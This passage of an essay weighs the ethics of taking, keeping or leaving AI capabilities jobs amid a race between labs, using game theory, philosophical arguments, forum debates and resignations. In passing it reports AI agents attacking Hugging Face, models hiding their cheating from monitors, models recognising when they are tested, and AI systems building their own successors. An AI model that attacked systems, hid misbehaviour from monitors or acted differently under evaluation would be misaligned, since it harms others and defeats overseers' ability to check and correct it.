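A company may accept all this and still object that waiting achieves little because its rivals will carry on. Anthropic's policy has moved towards this view. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early company policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in those circumstances. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, so it can evidently pause without a general pledge.

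The objection is strongest when the danger comes from whoever first builds superintelligence, because a careful lab that stops while a careless one continues may only lose its influence. But a lab's own systems can also do harm before anyone builds superintelligence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, and OpenAI could have prevented that attack by waiting for better safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing.

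Ngo adds that the rivals were often more alike than people assumed. Many of those who might have built a chatbot if OpenAI had not were also researchers who said they cared about alignment and believed somebody else would go ahead anyway. He advises each of them to choose as if deciding for many others in the same position. This rule would have favoured waiting, though it can't do much about a competitor who isn't worried at all.

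A lab can also make its restraint conditional. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which then had the strongest model, release nothing stronger until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. The company would have given up relatively little, because it could have resumed releases as soon as its lead was in danger. The pause would also have given other labs less reason to hurry.

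Shared rules would go further. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to set safety standards and hoped to form it by early 2027. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, OpenAI wants labs to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards work before they cross each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't define the threshold or how a lab would pass.

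A supplier like Mechanize before the Google deal doesn't have to wait for the labs to settle this. Barnett could make his condition of adequate safety measures testable by selling only to labs that have a safety case for the model they are training and have let outsiders check it. The company would probably lose some sales to less demanding suppliers, and the labs would hardly slow down, but its engineers could at least tell when the condition had failed.

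## Blaming the rules or the people: "hate the game, not the player"

A supplier that turned careless labs away would lose their business to competitors. People who notice this often blame the competition and conclude that nobody should condemn a supplier for following its incentives. A common saying for this attitude is "hate the game, not the player." Applied to AI, it means opposing the race between companies, and the money and status that drive it, without condemning the engineers and founders who take part.

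Some people adopt the attitude as a tactic, because they think denouncing engineers takes effort that could go into changing the law. Others mean that the engineers aren't to blame. Only this moral claim can help someone defend a capabilities job, because the tactic could be wise even if every engineer were guilty.

The saying seems fair in basketball, where the losing team often fouls on purpose late in a game to stop the clock. Fans who find this tedious mostly blame the rules. A team that refused to foul would be more likely to lose, the players didn't write the rules, and many of them might be glad to see the tactic banned. Their opponents also agreed to play under the same rules. The excuse gets weaker if any of this changes. A player who persuaded the league to keep allowing the tactic couldn't fairly blame the rules, and the excuse wouldn't cover fouls that injured spectators, who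 never agreed to play.

So the AI race excuses someone only if holding back alone would hurt him or achieve nothing, and if he wants better rules but has little power to get them. Harm to bystanders is harder to excuse, since most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill aren't part of the race.

### Whether racing pays

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or race ahead. The table gives made-up results for Lab A, and higher numbers are better. Lab B faces the same choice with the same numbers.

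| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 3 | 0 |
| Lab A races | 4 | 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by waiting. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The saying is persuasive here because both labs would welcome a rule that made them wait, and neither can make the other wait on its own.

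All of this depends on the lone racer's 4, which assumes that a lab racing alone wins the prize and escapes the danger. But an AI catastrophe would kill the winner's staff and shareholders along with everyone else. If that risk lowers the lone racer's result to 2, A still does better to race when B races, but when B waits, A now does better to wait too, getting 3 instead of 2. Once both labs are waiting, neither gains by starting to race.

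A's best choice then depends on the probability q that it assigns to B waiting. Waiting is worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so waiting is better when q is above one half. A lab that races in this position can say that it thought its rival would probably race, but not that it had to race.

A catastrophe caused by B would hit A even if A had waited, so both numbers in the right-hand column should be lower too. Lowering them by the same amount doesn't change A's best choice. But a second racer may make a catastrophe more likely, perhaps because each lab then has less time for testing. If that added risk lowers A's payoff by more than 1, A should wait whatever B does.

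Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people overlook this because they can see the labs racing. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Labs may likewise be rushing to build AI even though rushing is bad for the labs themselves. She also imagines rival cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a city has little reason to want a bigger horse just because its neighbour has one.

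Grace objects to two uses of the word "race". Labs use it to justify doing serious harm to other people, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume their rivals will never stop. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used it in the second way in September 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". His argument leaves out the possibility that the winning country's own AI destroys that country.

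Grace's argument shows that the labs should explain why racing is in their interest, but it doesn't show that racing isn't. For an optimist who puts the risk at 2%, the lone racer's result stays near 4. Even if racing is a bad bet for a lab over twenty years, its leaders could profit within five, because they can sell their shares years before anything goes wrong.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing agents that work alone on long tasks and lose almost none of their projected revenue, because most of what people want from language models doesn't need such agents. He suspects that the companies build them because their leaders see them as the best route to superintelligence. His claim about revenue looks too strong, given how many customers these companies have won with coding agents. But if he is right about the motive, the leaders would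 build the agents even without rivals, so competition would do very little to excuse them.

### Players who like the game

A prisoner's dilemma excuses a lab for hurrying only if the lab would rather that everyone waited. An optimistic developer would rather that everyone hurried, because he thinks faster AI will save lives, and he would hurry even without competitors. Mechanize announced full automation as its purpose, and its founders didn't claim that a rival had forced them into it. Telling their critics to "hate the game" would miss the point, because the founders approve of the game. They have to justify their work, rather than excuse it, by showing that the outcome is worth the risk.

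The saying fits the worried insider better. Fortune (2026), reporting a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, describes the theory that a company should build advanced AI first because no rival would act as responsibly. Someone who believes this can sincerely wish that nobody were racing. But every lab can believe that it is the most responsible, and they can't all be right. If several labs act on this belief, they create the race that each then uses to justify taking part.

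The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*, an article about the launch of Mechanize, comes close to excusing the company's founders. It accepts that they mean well and doubts only how much free will they will keep "once they enter the game". It compares the money they need from investors to a rope around their necks, loose at first, that will eventually make them give way. Such pressure might partly excuse a founder who sold to a careless lab because he couldn't otherwise pay his staff. It is a much weaker excuse for entering the game, since anyone who takes money from investors knows the investors will want a return.

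*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post of career advice, also describes labs as places where institutional pressure can distort everything employees do. It still calls signing up for frontier capabilities research one of the worst mistakes a person can make. The two claims are consistent, because if a workplace is likely to distort your judgement, that is a reason to think harder before you join it.

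In *What just happened?*, Ngo treats almost every capabilities researcher as steered mainly by local incentives and by power. He directs most of his criticism at alignment researchers, because they think more earnestly about their effect on the world. This is sensible advice about where criticism might work, but it is an odd measure of guilt, since a person could then escape blame by caring less. His description of capabilities researchers also fits the founders of Mechanize badly, since they knew the arguments about AI risk well.

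### What a role can excuse

Business ethics has an old version of this dispute. Albert Carr, in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), compared business to poker. Poker players hide their strength and mislead each other, and nobody thinks worse of them for it, though everyone would object to marked cards. Carr concluded that businesspeople may bluff within the law, even where private morality would condemn them.

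Poker players know that the others are bluffing, and they can leave the table. People whose lives are at risk from AI can't opt out, and most of them never chose to take part. Carr also relied on the law to define cheating. Few laws yet limit how quickly a company may build advanced AI, so the companies largely decide for themselves what the rules allow.

Arthur Applbaum attacked the general idea in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). He discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for Louis XVI, then beheaded him and later some of the revolutionaries who had voted for his death. Sanson could say that he was just doing his job, as a lawyer might say of misleading a jury. Applbaum replies that a profession can give an act a new name without changing what the act does to the person it affects. If the act would otherwise wrong that person, somebody has to give a reason,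 beyond the existence of the job, why he should accept the practice.

An engineer who says that he only builds training environments is in a similar position. He is still helping to make AI more capable, and the strangers he may endanger can ask why they should put up with it. If he is optimistic, he can answer that they will probably live longer and better lives. That may be a good answer, but it would be just as good from someone with a different job, so his role adds nothing to it.

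Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, developed a related but more demanding idea in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness after a developer buys her building. The developer, the landlords and Sandy's employer all follow accepted rules, and she still can't find a flat she can afford near her work. Young thought it was usually a mistake to look for a culprit in such cases, and that everyone whose actions help produce the injustice shares a responsibility to join with others to change the rules. How much a person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in changing things, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

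By these standards, an engineer at a leading lab has a lot to do, because he is well paid, his employer needs him, and he has hundreds of colleagues he could act with. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came to a similar conclusion. They gave the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose systems, and judged users and the public the most exposed. They also rated competition between AI developers or states among the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years.

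Martha Nussbaum raised a problem for Young in her foreword to the book. Someone who has a duty to help change an unjust system and does nothing has, after a while, failed in that duty, and it is strange to say that he still isn't to blame. An engineer who has been at a lab for ten years and never tried to do anything about the race is harder to excuse than one who joined last month and has hardly had time to try. Young also still assigned ordinary blame to people who do identifiable wrongs, and such wrongs are easier to find among a handful of AI companies than in a housing market with thousands of landlords.

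### The dispute over stigma

In 2025 Nate Soares urged people on the forum LessWrong to speak about AI danger with more courage. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that this should include moral judgements on the people who build AI, lead the companies, fund them or defend them online. He argued that people morally judge other people, not abstract forces such as runaway competition. In his view, anyone who says the industry is endangering every child on Earth but won't condemn those responsible will seem not to believe it. Miller wanted the industry's workers shamed and ostracised, though he later said they could be accepted again if they blew the whistle on their employers.

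A capabilities researcher at Anthropic called this unhelpful. He thought most lab employees fell between ordinary people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. He also thought working at a lab took less of a failure of character than working for a tobacco company, even if it could do far more harm. He would condemn only particular acts, such as breaking commitments or making cowardly public statements to win favour.

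He says he does capabilities work because he thinks that doing it at Anthropic lowers existential risk overall, but he sees about a 25% chance that this is "a horrible mistake". He thinks the same work at other labs is probably quite bad for the world. With those odds, his job is worth doing if the good it does when he is right exceeds a third of the harm it does when he is wrong. He is justifying his work as a worried insider, without blaming the game. His critics can fairly ask how he estimated the good and the harm, and what would raise his 25% enough to make him leave.

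Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought AI workers felt better about themselves only because society had spent decades stigmatising tobacco and had barely started on AI. The researcher replied that such a calculation is no way to judge the character of people who reject its premises. For example, he didn't consider those who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century unusually evil.

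Another participant objected that not knowing the consequences doesn't remove responsibility for them. Someone who helps elect a politician who turns out to be corrupt and causes thousands of deaths should help to clean up. The law can also make a company pay for harm done by its product even if it followed every safety procedure. These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Miller wanted. Legal liability without fault mostly determines who should pay, and a company can owe compensation without being wicked. The Anthropic researcher accepted that many lab employees might be guilty of negligence or wilful ignorance, but he thought most people in their place would have the same failing. His critic answered that most people never seek that much power over others, and that those who do take on a duty to use it well.

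Some participants wanted to condemn the work without condemning the person. One cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans who torment him, and his wife, Berurya, tells him to pray for an end to sins rather than sinners. This participant thought it fair to tell an engineer that his work was evil, but thought that calling him evil would close off conversation and make it harder for him to change his mind gradually. Someone else was afraid of being wrong, because anyone who helps ostracise an innocent man owes him more than an apology.

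Miller replied that people had tried talking for a decade while AI capabilities got further ahead of safety. He added that the companies pay employees so much that the employees ignore their qualms, and he thought this made them individually at fault. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said the tactic would only make him less willing to talk to Miller's side, especially after the thread turned to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann.

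Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the optimistic developer. Miller's strongest charge is against people who know the work is deadly and do it for the money, and the optimist believes it isn't deadly. To fault him, a critic would have to show that he formed that belief carelessly.

### Whether shunning would work

Effective altruists had argued about this some years earlier, after one of them complained about meeting so many capabilities researchers at social events. He pointed out that nobody there would be relaxed about meeting a lobbyist for nuclear weapons. Because members care what other members think of them, he believed that withholding approval could lead people to change careers, just as social pressure had helped make him a vegan.

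His opponents pointed out that people worried about AI are a small minority in the field. Researchers they shunned would still have plenty of friends and employers, and might turn against safety work. Shunning would also drive away people who had set up safety teams inside OpenAI and DeepMind, or who planned to gain experience in capabilities work before moving to safety. The complainant doubted that many people with such plans ever moved. He suggested offering goodwill only to people who had made definite commitments in advance. In his own group of crypto investors, for example, every member has to give away any gains above $2 million after tax.

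Ngo had defended tolerance in that discussion, though he also resolved to tell capabilities researchers politely that he thought their work was very harmful. Four years later he wrote that the complainant had been much closer to the truth. But he thought both of them should have asked whether anyone could distinguish alignment research from capabilities research well enough to know whom to shun.

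Shunning has worked in science. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, other scientists condemned him almost immediately, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But nearly all of his colleagues agreed that he had done wrong, whereas AI researchers disagree about capabilities work. A boycott by some of them would mostly split the field into camps. It could also punish labs for being open, because critics find more to attack at a lab that publishes its failures than at one that hides them.

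### Admitting self-interest

Some people would go easier on an engineer who says openly that he wants the money. The commenter whose group had kept its ideas about language models quiet argued that few people can keep turning down money and status. He expected most people to find reasons why the rewarded choice is also the right one, and thought that intelligent people only find cleverer reasons. Another commenter answered that he would understand someone who preferred money and prestige to slowing AI down, and wouldn't judge that person harshly, but he was troubled by the suggestion that everyone rationalises.

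The honest mercenary has some advantages over the rationaliser. He doesn't mislead colleagues about the danger, and governments know they can change his behaviour by changing what pays. A rationaliser spreads his error to people who trust him. Critics may unintentionally encourage rationalising when they criticise people for admitting personal motives. One of Sevilla's defenders suspected that Sevilla's real offence was mentioning his relatives aloud, since many people who want AI slowed down are thinking of their families too.

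But honesty removes only the blame for deceiving people. If the mercenary believes that his work endangers strangers, he is knowingly putting them at risk for money, which is normally worse than doing it by mistake. The optimistic developer does better than either of them if he admits what he stands to gain and lets people with nothing to gain check his reasoning.

### Promises to funders and colleagues

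Breaking a promise is wrong whether or not AI turns out well. A participant in the Mechanize dispute remarked that a person could betray a community while trying to slow AI down. Broken commitments are therefore a separate ground for blame, and optimists and pessimists about AI could agree on it.

Epoch got most of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that supports AI safety work. In February 2023 Epoch also asked effective altruists for donations to fund it until September 2025. One commenter asked whether Epoch should have offered to return any unspent money if its views changed during that period. He compared it to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre, which he said shouldn't use progressives' donations to promote its new position. He admitted that Epoch's change was smaller and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts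 they paid for.

Sevilla replied that he had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this and that his staff held a range of views. Others noted that Barnett had never hidden his opinions, so funders who wanted a different outlook could have asked.

Critics also suspected that the foundation's money had paid for early work on the startup. One critic worded this loosely enough to suggest that the foundation had chosen to fund Mechanize, but agreed to correct it when challenged. He found no evidence that the founders had built their product while at Epoch. Nobody in these discussions identified a promise the founders had broken. The founders disappointed people who had assumed they were allies, which is a much smaller wrong than breaking a promise, unless they encouraged that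 assumption.

The case against Anthropic is stronger here, because it publicly pledged to pause and then dropped the pledge. Competition is a weak excuse, because such a pledge is easy to keep while a company is comfortably ahead, and people value it mainly for when rivals are close. Anthropic did at least announce the change, which gave employees who had joined because of the pledge a chance to reconsider.

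### Whether the players try to change the rules

People who say they dislike the game can show it by supporting different rules. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to back international work on tools for managing the pace of advanced AI, according to PlayGround.ru's *Сотрудники крупнейших мировых компаний, занимающихся ИИ, призывают к замедлению темпов его разработки*. One critic of the labs welcomed the statement but noted that an executive could sign it without changing anything he did.

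That is true, but a letter can still help. If the labs are in the version of the game where each does best to wait if the others wait, each needs to know whether the others would. Signatures from many employees at several companies are some evidence that they might.

Dario Amodei went further in an essay that September. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*, a hostile commentary, sets out his three proposals. First, outside evaluators from groups such as METR would work inside AI companies, check whether they kept their safety commitments, and report breaches, much as supervisors do in some banks. Second, democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to AI progress. Third, those democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance. A company could accept the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, so the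 first proposal tests sincerity better than the other two. Amodei still worries about a Chinese lead and doesn't propose that American labs stop alone.

Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also called for slower development. President Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax and said a slowdown would only help China. Congress had made little progress. So the companies could fairly say they had asked for rules and not received them.

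Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, describes earlier requests for restraint. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on developing the most powerful systems, and Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation. Less than two years later, most of the companies were racing for market share and talking mainly about benefits.

A company's lobbying is a better guide to what it wants than its speeches are. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote on X that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can have honest reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as wanting one national law instead of fifty state laws, but then it should be pressing for a national law at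 least as strict. A lab that calls for restraint while fighting audits is like the basketball player who persuaded the league to keep the rule, and its conduct would also be wrong under Heath's ethics of competition.

Optimistic developers don't face this charge of hypocrisy. Barnett thinks societies tend to regulate new technology too heavily, so he can consistently oppose rules that would slow AI. But he can't also say that the lack of such rules left him no choice.

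The critic who found "Pacing the Frontier" too easy to sign listed actions that would be stronger evidence of good faith, and estimated the chance that at least one leading lab would take each within a year. He gave 60% to a lab supporting a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, 40% to one backing a binding law that it had previously opposed and that went against its commercial interests, and 10% to one giving up its right to approve what outside evaluators publish. He gave 1% to a lab consistently and publicly supporting an American bill to pause AI development if other countries did the same.

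## Deciding whether to take, keep or leave a capabilities job

An engineer with a job offer can decide whether to work at the lab and on what terms, though he can't make it support a bill. Before he answers, while it is easier to be honest, he should write down what the work would speed up, how large he thinks the risk is, and what would change his mind. He should then ask someone with no stake to check his reasoning, name the events that would make him leave, and decide what he will say in public.

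Suppose an AI company offers Elena and Martin the same job, building training tasks for coding agents, at the same pay. Elena is an optimistic developer who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%. Martin puts it at 20% and would join as a worried insider, hoping to lower the risk.

### What the work would speed up

Elena and Martin ask the hiring manager which ability the tasks should improve, because "building training tasks" could mean almost anything. He says the company wants agents that can work alone for several days, and that good tasks for this are scarce. They now agree that one engineer's work would help such agents arrive sooner, though probably only slightly. Elena considers this a benefit, while Martin considers it a harm.

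Indirect effects are easier to miss. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) looked for them in his own work shortly after GPT-4 came out. He designs experimental software and wanted to build a reading tool that used a language model. He wouldn't have felt comfortable working on AI capabilities directly. No single moral theory convinced him, so he went through several and kept what he found useful.

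He began with utilitarianism. An acquaintance told him that he was too unimportant to speed anything up, and he agreed about his direct effect. But young designers follow his example, startups copy his research without adopting his ethics, and their products attract investors. He therefore decided to publish AI work only if he expected it to do significant good, and to avoid hype when he published.

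He also thought that if everyone felt free to invent useful AI tools in apparently harmless fields, people would probably lose jobs faster than they could find new ones. Yet a ban on every tool that displaces workers would have ruled out the steam engine, and any subtler rule would require predictions that nobody can make. He settled for a personal limit, and won't work on AI likely to displace many workers directly until they have better protection. He accepts that this rules out self-driving cars, even though they might prevent road deaths. Elena would object that people could also die because of his caution. He answers that governments could tax the gains and support the displaced drivers, but his refusal to help doesn't make that tax more likely.

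The other traditions mostly changed what Matuschak paid attention to. The Christian command to love his neighbour led him to collect stories from individuals AI had affected, and to give extra weight to the least fortunate. Buddhist ideas about craving and aversion helped him notice when a project attracted him because he wanted applause or feared falling behind. Aristotle's idea of courage kept him from abandoning AI out of confusion. He took from Confucius the idea that a society can itself suffer harm. The American philosopher John Dewey wanted the people affected by a decision to have a part in it, so Matuschak promised the public a way to object to his first AI system and have it withdrawn.

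Nearly all the traditions he drew on added a restriction, although someone choosing from so many could easily have picked whatever permitted his favourite project. The main exception was a Tantric idea that the playful wish to create deserves some moral weight of its own. He concluded that the reading tool was acceptable for now, with many conditions.

People often get this first step wrong by describing a job by its team's name. A "reliability" team may be making agents dependable enough to work without supervision, which is what Martin fears. A good test is whether someone who wants AI slowed down would accept the description as accurate.

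### The estimate and what would change it

Elena and Martin can put their estimates into the break-even formula for people alive now. At Elena's 2% risk, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by about 0.74 percentage points. At Martin's 20%, the threshold is about 0.6 points. The thresholds are close, but a year of safety research would have to remove 37% of the risk Elena sees and only 3% of the risk Martin sees. Elena can reasonably doubt that one year would achieve so much. If her estimate rose to 10%, a year would have to remove only about 7% of the risk, and her case for speed would be far weaker.

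She should therefore write down what evidence would raise it that far, such as models still hiding their cheating from monitors after developers have trained them to stop. Martin should write down what would reassure him. Good behaviour in tests may not be enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing they are being tested is now "just a daily fact" of the work. Martin would do better to ask for good behaviour in ordinary use, when a model has no sign that anyone is checking.

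An estimate such as "fairly low" is useless here because it is consistent with anything that happens later. Naming evidence that could arrive only with the catastrophe is also useless.

### Joining in order to have influence

Martin needs a second estimate, because he thinks the work itself is harmful. Suppose his engineering would add one chance in ten million to the risk of extinction. He would offset this if he had one chance in a thousand of making a change that lowered the risk by one in ten thousand. The numbers are invented, but to use them he has to name the change. As one of many engineers writing tasks, he can't name any. So he asks for the job of checking whether models can cheat the graders, with the power to hold a task back. If the company agrees, he has a definite way to lower the risk, and he can later count how often he used it.

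One defender of people who work on capabilities despite worrying about AI made a much broader claim, that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had helped even if the critics were right about nearly everything. He was willing to grant that researchers could solve alignment without capabilities work, that every company would use the solution, that finding it would take decades, that the leading labs had brought superintelligence up to five years closer, and that only a total stop could save humanity. He thought that by admitting AI might kill everyone, these leaders had still made a stop more likely than leaders who called the danger science fiction would have. He conceded that they had done harm if a stop was impossible and the other assumptions held.

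He is probably right that such admissions made worrying about the danger more respectable, but he was talking about chief executives. According to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it filed to go public, and hardly any of them can expect the public to notice what they say. He also argued that if worried people stay out of the field, its future professors and managers will be people who don't care about the risk. That argument applies to ordinary engineers too, but the effect takes years, and Martin doesn't think there are many left.

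A critic of Anthropic rejected this kind of calculation. He argued that building something that may kill everyone breaks a rule as plain as the one against murder. He said that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you may not join them, even if your method is slightly less likely to work. His opponent replied that Bob will live if everyone leaves him alone, whereas AI may kill humanity even if Anthropic stops. He thought a lab would be highly reckless if it alone could cause the catastrophe, since it could remove the danger by stopping. But he compared actual labs to countries that keep their nuclear weapons while working for mutual disarmament.

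The comparison is imperfect because a country's missiles discourage others from firing theirs, while a lab's stronger model tends to make its rivals hurry. Still, the critic's rule would forbid a job even if the job lowered the risk. The rule's great advantage is that someone with an offer can follow it without estimating his own influence, which people are bad at. If Martin accepts the rule, he should decline the offer.

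Some people would extend the objection to pure safety jobs. A contributor to *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* argued that lab leaders intend to keep building and rely on safety researchers to assure them that a way to control AI must exist. He therefore thought nobody should recommend working at the labs. Martin's good intentions don't rule this out, but he can ask whether the company has ever held back a model because its safety staff objected.

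### Someone with no stake

Elena and Martin should now give their notes to someone with no stake in the decision. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes what can happen without such a check. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and came to lead a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. He then had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers and journalists, and says he hadn't recognised the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

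He thinks the bias arises because Anthropic justifies building advanced AI partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors. If OpenAI turned out to be more responsible than they believed, they would find it harder to justify their own work. Coxon also told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. Martin should therefore ask his checker to examine his belief that other companies would do worse. Elena should ask hers to examine her belief that waiting achieves little, since her case depends on it.

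Zarkesh urges his former colleagues to talk to people outside Anthropic, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which adds that he described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there. This is good advice, though he may have new biases, because a person who has given up a job has reason to believe he was right to leave, and many of the people who changed his mind work for Anthropic's rivals. People usually go wrong by asking a friend who already agrees with them, or by asking only after they have accepted the offer.

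Matuschak also checked his own feelings, an idea he took loosely from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. He asked himself whether he seemed to be trying to "get away with" something. This takes little effort and may catch a bad decision early. But feeling much calmer after a month of deliberation, as he did, doesn't show that he decided well, because someone who has talked himself into a mistake will also feel calmer.

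### Conditions for leaving

Elena's case for the work depends on adequate safety measures, so her conditions for leaving should be about those measures. She might leave if the company released a model that had failed its own safety review, or if it stopped letting outsiders test its models. Martin would accept both conditions and add that he will leave if, after a year, he can't name a decision that went differently because of him. Elena doesn't need that condition because she didn't take the job to change the company.

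Neither set of conditions would have covered Coxon's reason for leaving. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He left because models were becoming harder to monitor and he expected competitive pressure to lead to cut corners. People who wait for a definite breach may wait too long if the danger grows gradually. To address this, Martin could also name a development, such as the company letting AI systems build their own successors before outside experts have approved its plan for controlling them.

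Many conditions are too vague to be useful. Dario Amodei wrote in November that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes this while arguing that developers should pause now. Amodei doesn't say in that statement what evidence would change his mind, and the people who would have to be convinced run the company. An engineer who promises himself that he'll leave "if it gets too dangerous" has the same problem.

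Even clear conditions can fail, because people loosen them when they are met. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped its pledge to pause. Each change had arguments behind it, and Zarkesh agrees that a lab can use a strong competitive position to influence the industry. But someone who joined when Anthropic was still unsure, and accepted each change, would end up doing work they would once have refused.

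To guard against this, Martin can give a copy of his conditions to the person who checked his reasoning. He may tighten them at any time, but he may loosen one only if she agrees, and never in the three months after it is triggered. If a trivial event triggers a badly written condition, he can explain to her in writing why he is staying, though having to do this more than once would be a bad sign.

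Coxon left after four months, and Anthropic's employees must stay for six before their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Elena and Martin should also review their conditions shortly before dates like this, while they can still see that the money is about to affect their judgement, and they need enough savings to leave. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as Global News reported.

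### What to say in public

Elena can speak freely, because her employer is unlikely to mind an employee who thinks AI will go well. An OpenAI employee with a similar outlook commented on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that he felt good about accelerating capabilities and opposed a general pause, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. If Elena makes a statement like this, she should mention her shares.

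Martin's position is more awkward. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau ask people like him to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on building such AI, at least until somebody knows how to do it safely. They also ask insiders to press their company to let staff say this without retaliation, and to tell the public if it refuses. They would praise people who speak out after joining a lab and distrust the motives of those who keep quiet.

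They have several reasons for this. A lab can also corrupt employees who speak out, but those who stay silent are more likely to change without noticing. Their silence also makes it easier for people who join for money or status to claim they are secretly working for safety. And if everyone keeps quiet, nobody learns how many others would like to stop. In his reply, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. He said he would probably quit if he believed that large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same, which he can learn only if they say so.

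A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed with the proposal. He thought a ban had no realistic chance, and expected public statements either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues whose help he needed. He would have been surprised if even 50 of the thousands of lab employees had endorsed such views. To change opinion inside a lab, he recommended a well-argued internal memo. He doubted a lab would sack someone for one blunt remark on a podcast, but thought it might stop approving that person's interviews.

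One of his opponents replied that a dozen respected people in a single lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He added that a lab that forbids even a passing remark in favour of stopping is using its safety researchers to look responsible, and that they could do similar work elsewhere. So Martin can ask in his interview whether he may say publicly that he would rather everyone stopped, and treat an evasive answer as a no.

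Staying quiet is different from misleading people. *Lying is cowardice not strategy* attacks insiders who say in private that AI progress should stop but won't say so publicly, and it rejects personal influence as an excuse for lying about serious matters. Martin can decline an interview without deceiving anyone. If he accepts and sounds cheerful about a technology he thinks has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, he will mislead his listeners about what he believes.

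The careers charity 80,000 Hours now encourages people to speak up inside the labs. In its podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls for staff who object loudly and sometimes quit in public. He thinks companies listen because many of their people want to do right, and because the companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. One of his complaints is about a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated. Under the draft, the government could have halted the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one court in Washington, and the order would have expired after 45 days. An employee who disliked the draft could have objected internally.

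This advice is for people who already have a capabilities job, or who have another good reason to take one. It doesn't replace MacAskill and Todd's warning to the charity's readers about seriously harmful jobs.

### What resignations have changed

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had at first decided only to leave, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that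 other key employees endorsed the warning. So at least some people could speak out and keep their jobs, though a new hire may have less freedom than a team leader.

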